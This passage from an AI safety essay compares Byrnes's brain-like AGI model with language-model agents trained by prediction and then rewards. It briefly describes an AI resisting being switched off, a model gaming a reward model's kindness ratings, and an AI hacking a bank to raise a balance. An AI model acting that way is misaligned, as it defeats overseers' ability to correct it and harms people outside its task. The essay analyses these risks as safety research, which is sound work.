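Even if both theorems apply to brains, they don't extend to Byrnes's conclusions about what motivates a system, because they only cover how a system represents the world. Two chess programs could represent the board in the same way even if one is rewarded for winning and the other for losing. Byrnes makes a similar point when he describes sociopaths who understand what is ethical but don't care about it. Networks trained only to predict text have also come to resemble the brain's language areas, although nothing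 in that training corresponds to hunger, sympathy or a wish for status.

Animals offer more direct evidence about the overall design. Byrnes cites figures showing that the telencephalon, which contains most of the learning subsystem apart from the cerebellum, makes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 51 per cent of a chicken's, 79 per cent of a chimpanzee's and 77 per cent of the brain in some parrots. Parrots and chimpanzees seem to have evolved their intelligence separately, and in both lineages the telencephalon came to make up most of the brain. That supports his view that flexible intelligence requires a great deal of learning machinery. But both inherited the basic layout from a common ancestor, so they don't show that evolution would produce it again from scratch, let alone that an engineer would choose it. As with universality, Byrnes would have to show that brains and future AGIs belong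 to the same class, which is so far only a plausible guess.

### Comparing the steps in language models

The strongest AI systems in late 2026 are language models that work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks on computers. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then train it with rewards, for example for answers that people prefer or for code that passes a test. We can apply Steel's method to these systems by comparing them with the brain at the steps that lead to Byrnes's second conclusion.

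| Step | Brain, on Byrnes's model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| The system learns its concepts | Yes | Yes |
| The author of the reward function can use names for those concepts | No | Yes |
| The reward function comes before the concepts | Yes | No |
| The author of the reward function can examine the trained system | No | Yes |

People learn words for their concepts too, but the genome can't use those words as developers can. By the time developers write a reward function, the network can already tell a kind reply from a cruel one, and they can write code that refers to kindness by name, asking a second language model to score replies for it. So the brain and the language model differ at the steps that matter most, much as mice and people do with aflatoxin, and the second conclusion doesn't carry over to language models in its original form.

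Byrnes partly answers this. He agrees that teaching an AGI concepts such as "being honest" and "being helpful" from labelled examples, and then making it value them, could be the start of a good plan, but he worries about unusual cases. For example, it is unclear whether talking someone out of believing in a false god is helpful, because the usual associations of "helpful" conflict, and the examples an AGI learned from may not resolve the conflict. He considers this problem unsolved and gives it five stars. It seems to apply to language models as much as to a brain-like AGI. If a developer rewards a model for replies that a second model rates as kind, the developer is also relying on the second model's judgement, and the first model may learn to produce whatever gets a high rating, even if it isn't kind.

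Being able to inspect a network helps less than it might seem to. Developers can read every connection strength in a language model, pause it, copy it and run the same input through it repeatedly, none of which evolution could do with a brain. But a list of connection strengths doesn't show what they represent. Byrnes describes the difficulty of finding the right pattern among millions, and he also expects an AGI's knowledge to grow to terabytes and to include ideas that no human has thought of. He suggests building a huge store of human-readable knowledge in advance, to use as a key to the AGI's knowledge, but he sees perhaps a 50 per cent chance that future programmers wouldn't use it or would gain very little from it.

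His objection that an AGI's concepts would keep changing is weaker for current language models because, as Asterisk points out, their store of knowledge is fixed after training. Developers can therefore study a trained network that stays the same. They would lose this advantage with language models that learned continuously.

The first conclusion carries over in part. MuZero learns nothing without rewards, but a language model trained without any can still continue a story in the voice of someone who wants revenge. It has learned to imitate people with goals, so some of what looks like motivation in a language-model agent comes from its training text. Rewards then change the agent's behaviour further, so its motives do depend on the reward function, as Byrnes concludes, but not all of them come from it.

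This is a bigger problem for the third conclusion. Byrnes argues that developers would have to add compassion deliberately and don't know how. But training a network on human writing produces imitations of both compassion and spite without any special effort. Nobody knows how far such imitation amounts to caring about anyone, or how much of it survives when developers reward the network for finishing tasks. So his argument doesn't show that a language-model agent will have motives unlike any human's. Such an agent could still be dangerous, since human motives often are, and badly chosen training rewards could give it stranger motives.

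### Whether these differences matter to Byrnes

Byrnes can accept all of this, because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI. According to Asterisk, he thinks researchers will eventually converge on a brain-like architecture that learns continuously. In January 2026 he estimated that superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, but allowed that it might come sooner or later. Marblestone writes that if language models turn out to be enough for AGI, we can learn little about AI safety from the brain model.

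Byrnes's reasons for this forecast are not strong. When a reader asked how brain-like AGI compares in safety with other kinds, he answered that he could vividly picture researchers taking the brain-like route, but could imagine other routes only as leading to the same result. That explains why he works on brain-like AGI, but his being unable to picture another route is poor evidence that there isn't one. Language-model agents have meanwhile kept improving without the architecture he expects. They may still reach a limit, but that is harder to assume now than in 2022, when he first published the posts.

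The choice may also be less stark than it sounds. When asked what makes an algorithm brain-like for his purposes, Byrnes said the most important thing is probably whether it is "actor-critic model-based RL". RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. A system of this type learns to predict what will happen, uses its predictions to consider possible actions, and learns to estimate how good each action is. Byrnes thinks at least some of his conclusions would apply to such a system, but he makes no promises because the category includes many different designs.

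Developers already train language-model agents with rewards, so these agents fall between a pure imitator of text and the machine Byrnes has in mind. The more an agent's behaviour comes from rewards rather than imitation, the better his first and third conclusions should apply to it. The second would still not apply in its original form if the network learns from text before anyone writes the reward function.

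### Why Hawkins sees little danger

Hawkins and Byrnes agree on most of the relevant neuroscience, so their disagreement about the risk of a catastrophic accident must come from somewhere else.

Even if a cortex alone is as harmless as a map, to conclude that AGI is safe Hawkins must also assume either that people won't add goals to the cortex or that they will find it easy to add harmless ones. Byrnes says that Hawkins takes no interest in how people would build the steering part, although the safety of the whole machine depends on it.

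Byrnes needs extra premises too. He assumes that developers will attach a reward function to the learning part, because a machine that pursues goals is more useful than one that only answers questions about the world. He also assumes that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would reliably keep an AGI under control, and that even harmless-sounding ones might not. Finally, he assumes that a capable machine with almost any long-term goal would have reason to resist being switched off.

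None of these three premises is about the brain. The second gets some support from the claim that code can't refer directly to learned concepts, so learning from scratch supports it indirectly. But a reward function could also fail simply because its designers didn't foresee everything it would reward, as when an AI rewarded for increasing a bank balance hacks into the bank. Hawkins could accept proof that the cortex learns from scratch and still disagree with Byrnes about the danger.

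Language models provide better evidence on the first premise than the brain does. A network that has only learned to predict text is a little like Hawkins's map, since it contains a great deal of knowledge but nobody has yet trained it to carry out tasks. Developers then used rewards to turn such networks into agents, much as Byrnes expected people to do with an artificial cortex, although he doesn't consider these networks brain-like.
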